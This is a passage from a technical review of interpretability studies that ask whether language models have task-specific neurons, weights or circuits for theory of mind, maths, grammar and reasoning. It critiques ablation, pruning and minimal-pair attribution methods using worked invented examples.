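| Activity recorded | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
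| Units disabled | Highest *t* | Largest *t* of either sign, if significant |
| Controls | Lowest *t*; random | *t* closest to zero |
| Scoring | The model writes a letter | Probability of each answer |
| Tests outside the target area | Arithmetic units on social tests | Language; entity tracking and analogies in 13 models |

The simplest explanation is the small number of stimuli, since ten stories of each kind give noisy rankings. But it can't be the whole explanation, because five of the eight localizers had hundreds of stimuli and still did no better than their controls.

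The controls probably matter as well. Jamaa and colleagues compare top units with bottom units, but both groups may respond to the contrast, which would hide a real effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues put both groups into the network and compare them with units that don't respond, which makes an effect easier to find. But they don't compare the network with random sets of units, as Jamaa and colleagues do, so their advantage of 0.06 might disappear under that control.

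Scoring could also contribute to the difference in results. A damaged model that starts a sentence instead of writing an answer letter is marked wrong even if it followed the story. If disabling any 1% of units sometimes has that effect, all three conditions in Jamaa and colleagues' study would show similar drops in accuracy unrelated to theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answers.

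Experimenters could find out which difference matters by changing one at a time, starting with the new stimuli and the old random controls. They should also test the same models on MATH with the social units disabled, since neither study measured how disabling those units affects maths. Without that test, even a clear effect on theory of mind could not establish a double dissociation between social reasoning and maths.

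## Mathematics: subtracting what general tasks also use

The arithmetic localizer may have failed because it compared hard sums with easy ones. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) instead compared maths problems with reading and general-knowledge questions. Their method, MathNeuro, lists the parts of a model that matter most for maths, then removes from the list any that are also among the most important for a general task.

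### Two lists and a subtraction

The parts are weights rather than units. A weight is a fixed number, learned in training, that sets how strongly one unit's value feeds into another. The importance of the weight that connects input *j* to unit *i* is:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here |W_ij| is the absolute value of the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the input across all the tokens of a text (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The experimenter adds up each weight's scores over many texts, ranks the weights within each layer and keeps the top few percent. Doing this once with maths texts and once with general texts gives the two lists.

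Six invented weights from one layer show how it works:

| Weight | Size | Input on maths | Input on general text | Maths score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| c | 0.8 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 |
| d | 1.0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| e | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| f | 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 7 |

Which weights count as maths-specific depends on how long the lists are:

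| Length of each list | Maths list | General list | Maths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | a, e | b |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, e, f | b, c |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | a, e, f, c | b, d |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | a, e, f, c, d | b |
| 6 | all | all | none |

Weight c counts as maths-specific with lists of three but not with lists of four, although the weight itself is unchanged. Weight d counts as maths-specific with lists of four, even though its general score is half its maths score. A "maths only" weight is therefore one on the maths list that falls outside the general list, by a small or large margin, and general tasks may still use it.

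The subtraction does guard against one confound. Weight a has a large input on every text, much like a coordinate with a massive activation. Such weights will usually be on both lists and so be removed, which makes the remaining weights less likely than Liu and colleagues' networks to include a few parts that the model needs for all text.

### What pruning did to the scores

Christ and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. They took maths texts from GSM8K and general texts from either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading comprehension exams. They used 500 texts from each dataset, repeated the procedure five times with new samples, and tried eight cut-offs from the top 0.01% to the top 15% of weights. They then set the maths-only weights to zero and tested the models on RACE, MMLU and 200 GSM8K questions.

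They compared this with three baselines. The first removed the whole maths list without subtracting anything. The second, LAPE, identifies neurons that are active mainly on one kind of text. The third removed the same number of weights at random.

Removing all the weights on the maths list destroyed performance on GSM8K but also severely damaged it on RACE and MMLU. When only the weights that weren't also on the general list were removed, GSM8K performance still collapsed in all five models, while the general scores mostly fell about as much as after random pruning. LAPE didn't find parts that mattered for maths. In Llama 3.2 1B, the maths-only weights made up 1.84% of the model with RACE as the general task and 1.51% with MMLU. Each list held the top 15% of weights, so more than four fifths of the maths list was also on the general list.

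Christ and colleagues report each model at the cut-off that worked best, which ranged from 1% to 15%. To see what other cut-offs do, we can use Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, who reran the method on three models and list the results for ten cut-offs. They give relative changes, which convert to these scores for Llama 3.2 1B with MMLU as the general task:

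| Cut-off | GSM8K | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 34.0% | 45.8% | |
| 0.01% | 27.3% | 44.7% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 42.3% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 27% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 33.2% | 61% |
| 15% | 2.8% | 39.5% | 30% |

At a cut-off of 0.1%, the damage is mostly specific to maths. At 5%, the model is no worse at maths than it was at 1%, but it has lost most of its ability on MMLU. We would expect the partial recovery at 15% if longer lists overlap more, as in the invented example. Removing any set of weights this large might cause some of the loss on MMLU, but the tables don't include random pruning. The larger models lost less general ability. At a cut-off of 1%, Qwen3 4B fell from 73.5% to 2.5% on GSM8K but lost only about 10% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU.

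Shomali and colleagues also checked whether a few vital weights were responsible. They removed random portions of the maths-only set, three times for each portion size, and GSM8K accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the portion grew. Accuracy varied little between portions of the same size. If it had depended on a handful of weights, it would have varied widely according to whether a portion included them.

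Strengthening the maths-only weights gives weaker evidence than removing them. When Christ and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, GSM8K scores rose by 3 to 6 points, which is 6 to 12 more correct answers out of 200. They had picked the best of several multipliers and cut-offs, apparently using the same test questions. Scaling random weights also helped some models. Shomali and colleagues found no consistent gain in their two larger models.

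### Why the general test has to be new

Subtracting the weights that a general task also uses makes the remaining weights likely to look specific to maths when they are tested on that same task. Suppose the maths list has 100 weights, of which 40 also matter for reading, 30 matter for writing code but not for reading, and 30 matter only for maths. Subtracting the weights that matter for reading leaves 60. Removing those 60 harms maths but not reading, so the effect looks specific to maths, even though half of them also matter for code. A reading test can't reveal the overlap with code, because the experimenter has already excluded the weights that matter for reading.

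*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) has the same problem because it first excludes the neurons that several tasks share. The remaining neurons mainly affect their own task, but excluding the shared neurons already makes that result likely for those tasks.

The result isn't guaranteed, however, because a weight can be absent from the general list and still matter for the general task, as the losses on MMLU at higher cut-offs show. Christ and colleagues also tested the pruned models on eight datasets that they hadn't used to choose weights. Performance collapsed on the three maths datasets and mostly held on the five others. One of those five, a dialogue test called MuTual, isn't informative. Its scores stayed the same even after they removed the whole maths list, probably because the models were guessing from the start.

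Of the four remaining general tests, three ask the model to choose between short options about everyday situations, and the fourth measures how well it predicts encyclopedia text. The datasets are new, but like RACE and MMLU, they use ordinary prose and don't require working through a long problem. The results make it unlikely that the removed weights support all language processing, but they can't rule out that the weights also support code, formal logic or planning.

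Christ and colleagues used every MMLU subject, including several maths exams, so the subtraction may have discarded some real maths weights. Shomali and colleagues left out maths, physics, chemistry, computer science and other quantitative subjects. This gives a cleaner general list, but the general test then omits the subjects most likely to share weights with maths. They could have kept those subjects out of the subtraction and still tested the pruned model on them. If accuracy on physics and computer science collapsed along with accuracy on GSM8K, "quantitative problems" would describe the weights better than "maths".

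Maths may also be easier to disrupt. The random control is again too weak to settle this, since most random weights carry far less signal. A fairer control would reverse the subtraction, removing the weights that are on the reading list but not the maths list to see whether reading performance falls while maths performance holds. If it did, the two results together would be a double dissociation. Christ and colleagues leave the search for weights specific to other tasks to future work.

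### Reasoning, numbers or answer format

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to work out the steps, do the arithmetic and write everything down in a form the scoring program can read. Losing any of these abilities could bring the score close to zero.

Christ and colleagues show Llama 3.2 1B's answers to one math problem before and after pruning. Betty needs $100 for a wallet and has half of it. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. Before pruning, the model correctly answered that she needs $5 more. After pruning with RACE as the general task, it repeated that Betty's parents or grandparents gave her $15 as a gift until it ran out of space. The pruned model could still write a coherent explanation of a medical diagnosis, so it hadn't lost the ability to write at length. But this is only one example of each kind. Asking the model for many long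 answers without numbers, such as summaries or instructions, would show how general the repetition is.

Most of the general tests only require the model to choose an option, so they can't show whether pruning made it worse at writing long answers. MathQA, one of the three new maths datasets, is more useful here because it is also multiple choice. Christ and colleagues report that pruning effectively eliminated performance on the new maths tests. If that holds for MathQA considered separately, trouble with writing long answers can't fully explain the loss.

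Format clearly distorts some of the scores. Shomali and colleagues scored each answer with a strict scorer, which accepted only the prescribed final phrase, and a flexible one, which searched the text for a number. With RACE as the general task, removing about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its strict score from 73.5% to 87.7%, but its flexible score only from 81.5% to 85.3%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the pruned model wrote shorter answers and followed the format of the examples in its prompt more closely. At a cut-off of 0.1%, the strict score fell by 9 points and the flexible score by 45, so the apparent damage depended heavily on the scorer. At cut-offs of 1% and above, both scores were close to zero, and the choice of scorer no longer mattered.

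Some evidence suggests that the maths-only weights handle numbers more than reasoning. Shomali and colleagues strengthened these weights and examined the problems that a model could solve only after the change. The model's reasoning had usually stayed the same, but its arithmetic had improved. They also found that the weights for English, German, French and Hindi problems overlapped more than chance would predict, mostly in the middle layers. This overlap could reflect a shared ability to reason about the problems, but it could also reflect number handling, because translation leaves the numbers unchanged.

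It would help to test the pruned model on sums written in symbols, as with the language units, because these require almost no reasoning or writing. It would also help to test it on multi-step puzzles without numbers, such as working out who sits next to whom. If the model failed the sums but solved the puzzles, the maths-only weights would be mainly for numbers. If it failed both, those weights might be used for reasoning, or the puzzles might need some of them for another purpose.

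### Specific results without a subtraction

A study can avoid circularity in choosing a general test by selecting parts only for their effect on the target task. Bair and colleagues chose attention heads by how much removing them lowered the maths score, and used the general benchmarks only afterwards. Disabling five heads lowered GSM8K scores by 23 to 60 points in six models, and the average general benchmark score by no more than 1.3 points. They also set aside the universal heads, which is a kind of subtraction, but they identified those heads by their repeated appearance across several target tasks, not by their effect on the general benchmarks.

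Their results also suggest that the heads are involved in handling numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling just two heads lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, which was most of the drop. Earlier research on arithmetic had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. When Bair and colleagues chose heads using plain sums instead of word problems, disabling them still lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points, compared with 41 for heads chosen using GSM8K. The drop on word problems may therefore come largely from errors in the sums they contain.

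*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) extends this design to seven tasks. It suppressed the 0.5% of neurons with the most influence on one task, tested the model on the others, and repeated this for each task. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing a task's own neurons brought its score close to zero and tended to leave the other tasks unharmed. This pattern can't be explained by some tasks being easier to disrupt, because the models could usually still do each task when other tasks' neurons were suppressed.

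In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the same procedure brought nearly all the scores close to zero, whichever task the neurons came from. These models may rely on the same neurons for all seven tasks, or each set may include a few neurons that any output depends on. Subtracting the neurons that all seven sets share and then testing the models on an eighth task would help distinguish these explanations.

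## Grammar and reasoning: two measures of sharing that disagree

Researchers can also start from the tasks, by finding the parts of a model that each task uses and checking how many of those parts two tasks share. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks this way. Five are formal tasks, which test grammar, word forms and word meanings, and five are functional tasks, which test reasoning, factual knowledge or keeping track of a situation. In people, the language network handles formal tasks and is mostly not involved in functional ones. Hanna and colleagues measured sharing in two ways, and only one measure separated the formal tasks from the functional ones.

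### Minimal pairs

Each task consists of pairs of inputs with different correct answers:

| Task | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "The key on the cabinet" (is) |
| Pronoun gender | "The heroine went home because" (she) | The hero (he) |
| "Never" or "ever" | "The customer that the managers liked has" (never) | No customer (ever) |
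| Category words | "Roses are a type of" (flower) | Diamonds (gem) |
| Made-up plurals | One trult, then two (trults) | Two trults, then one (trult) |
| *Functional* | | |
| Who receives something | Mary and John go to a store, and John gives milk to (Mary) | Someone else gives the milk |
| Contents of boxes | What is in Box F? | What is in Box Q? |
| Coloured objects | What colour is the textbook? | Other colours, another object |
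| Later years | A war lasted from 1842 to 18 (43 or later) | From 1801 |
| Capitals | "France, whose capital," (Paris) | Italy (Rome) |

Both halves of the first pair require the model to read English, recognize a noun and expect a verb. They differ in whether the subject is plural, so a part of the model that behaves differently on the two halves probably handles that difference or something that follows from it. The coloured-objects pairs, by contrast, change several details at once, which may be one reason that task's circuits contain more than four times as many connections as those for verb agreement.

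Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples per task in five models that had not been trained to follow instructions: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. They also ran the capitals task in reverse, asking for the country.

### From a pair to a circuit

The circuits are made of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The direct way to test a connection is to give it the value it has on the altered input and see how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. That takes one run per connection, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effect instead. In its simplest form, for a single neuron, the estimate is:

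score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered input) × gradient

The gradient is how much the preference for the right answer would rise if the activation rose by one. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2.0 on "The keys on the cabinet" and 0.5 on "The key on the cabinet", and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1, or 0.15. Changing the neuron's value from 2.0 to 0.5 on the "keys" sentence should therefore lower the model's preference for "are" by about 0.15. A neuron with a value of 40.0 on both inputs scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

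The gradient on the original input alone can be misleading. If the model already gives "are" a probability close to 1, a small change in a neuron may barely affect the output, even when the answer depends on that neuron. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the altered input and the original. For a connection, the method multiplies the sending component's activation by the receiving component's gradient at each coordinate and adds up the products.

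They then ranked the connections by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, because parts that push against the right answer also belong to the mechanism. Starting from the top, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do most of the task alone, while everything outside it took its values from the altered input. They call this measure faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − altered) / (intact − altered)

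Suppose the preference for "are" is 0.8 in the intact model, −0.7 on the altered input and 0.6 with only the circuit working normally. The faithfulness is then 1.3 / 1.5, or 0.87, which passes the study's threshold of 0.85. The circuits that passed in the study were small, averaging 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement and 3.00% for coloured objects.

Hanna and colleagues prefer this approach to AlKhamissi and colleagues' language localizer. They object to zero ablation and say that comparing activity tends to select outlier units, whose values are up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. The outlier problem affects the localizer less than they suggest, because its *t* statistic accounts for variability.

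### Circuits for grammar overlap little

The first measure of sharing is overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The second is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when it runs another task. The table gives medians over pairs of tasks:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
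| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.11 means they share 20. That is far more than chance, since two random circuits, each with 2% of the model's connections, would overlap by about 0.01. But it is low compared with the overlap between circuits for two versions of the same task. The circuits for naming capitals and naming countries overlapped by 0.43, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of one task.

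If a model has a counterpart of the human language network, overlap among the formal tasks should be high, because the human network responds to both grammar and word meaning. But overlap among formal tasks was hardly higher than overlap between formal and functional ones. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the groups mixed formal and functional tasks.

Circuits for functional tasks might share parts with those for formal tasks only because the functional tasks are written in English. To check, the researchers added two tasks without sentences: sums such as "25 + 3 =", which they ran only in Llama-3, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so English sentences don't seem to explain much of the overlap.

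Some of the sharing comes from feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs. Every circuit included all of them, and most of the connections common to every circuit ran from one block to another, at all depths. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone and say that it accounts for most of the overlap, but their figures are hard to reconcile with that. Removing the backbone shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two equally large circuits with an overlap of 0.11 share only a fifth of their connections, so removing the shared connections can't halve them. Hanna and colleagues may have removed other connections too.

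The backbone also doesn't have to be a general network, because each block contains thousands of neurons and different tasks may use different ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. At the level of neurons, almost no two tasks' circuits overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But this low overlap is weak evidence for separate networks, since even different examples of the same task share few neurons. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit.

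### Running one task's circuit on another

The second measure separates formal from functional tasks, although overlap does not. Circuits from formal tasks did better than circuits from functional tasks on other formal tasks, and the reverse held for functional tasks. This resembles a double dissociation, except that the experimenters kept each circuit working instead of disabling it. Differences in circuit size can't explain this pattern, because larger circuits would have helped on both kinds of task.

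The difference from the mixed pairs is small, however, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge. A task's own circuit has a faithfulness of at least 0.85, while a circuit for one formal task has a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another, about an eighth as much.

Clustering the tasks by which circuits performed them well separated them more clearly, with all five formal tasks in one cluster, four functional tasks in another and the two capital tasks in a third. But tasks with similar profiles can't always be performed by each other's circuits. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for parsing a sentence and parsing a sum sometimes clustered close together, although neither circuit could do the other task well.

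The separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from neurons, their term for single coordinates of a component's output. At both levels, formal and functional circuits each performed clearly better on their own type of task than on the other. The overlap between circuits still didn't divide the tasks into formal and functional groups.

### How the measures come apart

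Overlap counts every connection equally, however much it contributes. If two circuits with 100 connections each share 20, and those 20 carry nearly all the information about whether the subject is plural, each circuit might do well on the other's task despite an overlap of only 0.11. Kisako and colleagues suggest this explanation for similar disagreements in their results, and warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean two mechanisms are independent.

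Different components may also do the same job. If a model had two routes that both carried the subject's number, the search might return one for verb agreement and the other for made-up plurals. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits each perform a task almost as well as the full model. Low overlap between two tasks may then depend on which circuits the search happened to return. The choice of search method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of whole components, the two circuits for the same task overlapped at only 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped at 0.56.

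Overlap can also be high when performance is poor. A circuit passes information along a chain, so one missing part can stop it from working. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the same three researchers used an earlier version of the scoring method to build a circuit for identifying who receives something. It contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit that others had found by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes two circuits, each for a different variant of one task, that share about 63% of their connections (an overlap of 0.46). On one variant, that variant's own circuit reached a faithfulness of 93%, but the other circuit reached only 39%.

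Two circuits may also share a component that does a different job in each, like the attention head whose influence changed with the question in Mohapatra and Bassett's study. Measuring the overlap between the circuits would not detect this difference, because a shared component counts the same whatever it does in each.

### What either measure says about specific and general networks

The amount of overlap between two networks can't establish whether they are task-specific or general. A circuit's performance on the other task is better evidence of generality, because good performance shows that the circuit contains enough of what that task needs. But this performance depends on the circuit's size. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out a sum could also solve sums reasonably well. They attribute this to extra connections that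 spelling doesn't need, because this kind of transfer weakened when they kept only the smallest circuit that passed the 0.85 threshold.

A circuit that performs poorly on the other task isn't sufficient for it, but may still be necessary. Testing this requires disabling the circuit and running the second task. Li and Subramani ran a similar test, disabling only the components that belong to one task's circuit but not another's. Disabling those components for addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, disabling such components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So the fact that a component belonged to only one of two circuits was poor evidence that it served only one task.

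Minimal pairs also make a general network hard to detect. A part that does the same work on both halves of every pair gets a score near zero, so it is unlikely to be included in any circuit. It also keeps working during the faithfulness test, even though it is outside the circuit. A model could therefore have a network that supports all text processing and still produce the low overlaps that Hanna and colleagues found.

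This separation may be narrower than one between grammar and reasoning. Verb agreement and made-up plurals both depend on singular and plural, while three of the functional tasks ask the model to pick out a word from earlier in the text. Circuits for grammatical number and for copying could produce part of it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models don't process all grammar the same way. It found a shared mechanism for sentences such as "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of a later verb, but no unified mechanism for words such as "ever".

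Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have no single formal network made of the same parts, but that formal circuits resemble each other in the tasks they can perform. They consider a circuit's performance on another task a valid measure of similarity because it gives important connections more weight. They could also have weighted overlap by importance, but their scores rank connections better than they measure the size of each effect. They used the largest models the method could handle, at 2 to 8 billion parameters, and left out social reasoning because models of this size were poor at it. Their five functional tasks are too few to show whether different kinds of reasoning use different parts. Han and colleagues studied this question with 46 tasks.

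## Forty-six tasks and the neurons they share

Han and colleagues split reasoning into three domains (formal, physical and social) and added language as a fourth, using four human brain networks as a template. If language models are organised in the same way, tasks from one domain should share neurons. Disabling the neurons used for one task should then impair performance on other tasks in its domain, but not on tasks in other domains.

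### The tasks and the models

Each task consists of minimal pairs:

| Domain | Tasks | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) | "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 - 129 =" (3) | "130 - 129 =" (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck falls into a bath (floats) | An iron chain falls into a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost it (sad) |

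The formal tasks include nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on code and simple algorithms. The social tasks ask about emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms. Han and colleagues point out that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment of tasks to human networks is a hypothesis.

They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions: two each from the Mistral and Qwen families, one Llama and one OLMo. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons inside its feed-forward blocks. For every task, they gave each of these neurons an attribution score, which is the change in its activation between the two inputs, multiplied by its gradient. They took the scores at the last token before the answer, added them up over the task's examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523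 per model.

Each model's results include only pairs where it answered both halves correctly, and only tasks where it did so on at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both halves right on 25% of pairs. All six models reached the 60% threshold on 29 of the 46 tasks. OLMo reached it on the fewest tasks, 35, and the larger Qwen model reached it on all 46.

### Neurons in common

Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, where each list has about 1,770 neurons, overlaps of that size mean about 400 shared neurons within a domain and 100 across domains.

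Two random lists of that length would share only about two neurons, so even unrelated tasks share far more neurons than expected by chance. This is partly because the important neurons cluster in the middle and late layers. But even if they all lay in one tenth of the model, two random lists from that tenth would share only about 18.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks automatically by overlap, without using the domain labels. Agreement between the resulting four groups and the four domains was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance.

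### Every task's neurons against every other task

For the ablations, the researchers used each of the 46 tasks as a source of neurons and each of the other 45 as a target, which gives 2,070 pairs. They never tested a task with its own neurons ablated, because a loss in performance there would not show whether tasks share neurons.

Suppose the source is verb agreement and the target is subtraction. The model runs on "132 - 129 =", but the top neurons for verb agreement are set to the values they have on "130 - 129 =". If subtraction depends on the information those neurons carry about the numbers, the model should become more likely to answer 1 instead of 3.

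Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when source and target came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table breaks the results down by domain:

| Domain | Overlap within it | Overlap with other domains | Loss from its own neurons | Loss its neurons cause elsewhere | Loss from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
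| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Differences in how fragile the tasks are can't explain these results. Formal tasks lost the most accuracy, but ablating other domains' neurons lowered their accuracy by only 1.9 points, and language and formal reasoning form a double dissociation. Han and colleagues didn't ablate random neurons, but all the lists in a model are equally long, so lists from other domains can serve as controls. They are probably stricter controls than random neurons, most of which would do very little.

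The overall average of 25.9 depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Of the 580 within-domain pairs, 380 are formal, and formal tasks show the largest losses. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. The supplement's averages over the six models differ slightly from the main figures: 12.6% for overlap within domains, 23.5 points for losses within domains and 2.7 points for losses across domains. This is probably because the averages were taken in a different order. The main overlap figures average each pair of tasks over the models that passed both, while the supplement averages within each model first, and the models are missing different tasks.

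The results are weaker for social reasoning. Its tasks overlap significantly more with each other than with other tasks (p = 0.017), but neither ablation result is significant. Ablating social neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than it harmed other tasks (p = 0.074), or significantly more than ablating other domains' neurons harmed social tasks (p = 0.146). The test may be partly responsible. It shuffles the domain labels and counts how often a random grouping produces a difference as large as the real one. A random group of nine tasks would include about four formal ones, and those affect each other so strongly that random groups can often match a modest real effect. Social reasoning may still have its own neurons, but these ablations are weak evidence for them, and localizers had already struggled to find any.

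### One domain, or nearly one task?

Tasks in a domain might share neurons because they are almost the same task. Five of the eight language tasks test singular and plural forms, with three testing whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", one testing verbs and one testing made-up nouns. The nine arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of calculation in digits and in words. Han and colleagues write that formal tasks as different as arithmetic and code also share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains do, but they give no separate average for such pairs. That average would be the most informative figure for judging whether formal reasoning is one domain, and it would cover about two thirds of the formal pairs.

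Shared prompt templates could also raise the overlap among physical tasks, and might account for some of the overlap between physical and social tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples followed by a third case, and three social tasks also have two worked examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's circuit for a task changes with the prompt template.

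In other tasks, the altered input reverses the question but not the facts. In one physical task, the question changes from which of two objects is easier to stack to which is harder. In three logic tasks, it changes from which statement is right to which is wrong. The top neurons for these tasks may respond to this reversal, which has little to do with physics or logic.

Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the groups. They measured how alike the tasks' prompts are in four ways and repeated the grouping with each:

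| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings, which compare the meaning of whole prompts | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of the individual words | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors for the tokens | 0.04 |

None of the four measures of prompt similarity comes close to neuron overlap. The researchers also used a regression to predict the neuron overlap of two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they share a domain. Sharing a domain still mattered with every measure of similarity. Its coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, so similar meaning may account for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it. These controls compare the questions, not the answers. Because the attribution scores come from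 the token just before the answer, some shared neurons might help produce a certain kind of answer, such as a number. The overlap between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Another check used GPT-2, which is far too weak for most of the tasks. It answered both halves correctly on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both halves. The overlap between its tasks' neurons was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in each large model. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05).

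The datasets therefore don't produce four clear groups in every model. But comparing against GPT-2 is a weak test. If GPT-2 barely distinguishes two reasoning problems, its attribution scores for them may be mostly noise, and its top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons. A stronger test would use a mid-sized model that solves some of the reasoning tasks and fails others, to see whether the groups appear only where it succeeds.

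### What a minimal pair cancels

The study's main limitation comes from using minimal pairs, which also limited the work on circuits for grammar and reasoning. If a neuron has the same value on both inputs in a pair, it scores zero, and swapping the two values changes nothing. Both the selection of neurons and the main ablation test could therefore miss a neuron that every task needs.

Two invented neurons show how. Neuron A registers the last digit of the second number in a sum. Neuron B helps with any problem, whether it is a sum, a story or a piece of code. Suppose the model's preference for 101 over 102 on "86 + 15 =" is 3.0, and that effects follow the gradient in a straight line:

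| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Value on "86 + 15 =" | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Value on "86 + 16 =" | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attribution score | 0.3 | 0 |
| Preference lost with the altered input's value | 0.3 | 0 |
| Preference lost with the average value | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Preference lost with zero | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Setting neuron B to zero changes the preference from 3.0 to −1.0, so the model gets the sum wrong. The model would also get stories and code wrong. Yet B scores zero on the sum, and if it is equally active whether Ali wins or loses, it scores zero on that task too. B appears on none of the 46 lists. Even if someone added it to a list, the main test would show no loss on any task.

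Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same effect with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging values between the two runs reveals the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that recognize a political leader or prepare to name a country, because the model uses those equally for both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the technique for this precision. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) also uses a contrast to play down general reading comprehension and answer formatting. This helps researchers find out how a model tells two inputs apart, but makes it harder to find out whether the model also has a network that serves every task.

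The contrast also limits the comparison with the brain. Neuroscientists find the multiple demand network by comparing hard problems with easy ones. Han and colleagues deliberately kept the two halves of each pair about equally complex, so any extra activity a neuron shows on harder problems would cancel out. Their formal neurons may support arithmetic, logic and code, but the method couldn't have found a network that responds to difficulty of every kind.

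The language neurons have a similar problem, because the two studies select them differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units could include anything that helps a model process text. Han and colleagues compare pairs in which both halves are English, so activity from processing sentences in general cancels out, and the neurons they find respond to details such as singular or plural. The shared name is therefore no reason to expect that the neurons are the same or that disabling them would cause the same damage.

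### What zero and mean ablation add

Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B, this time setting the neurons to zero or to their average over a body of text. Each cell below gives the loss in the neurons' own domain, followed by the loss in other domains:

| Source of the neurons | Altered input's value | Average value | Zero |
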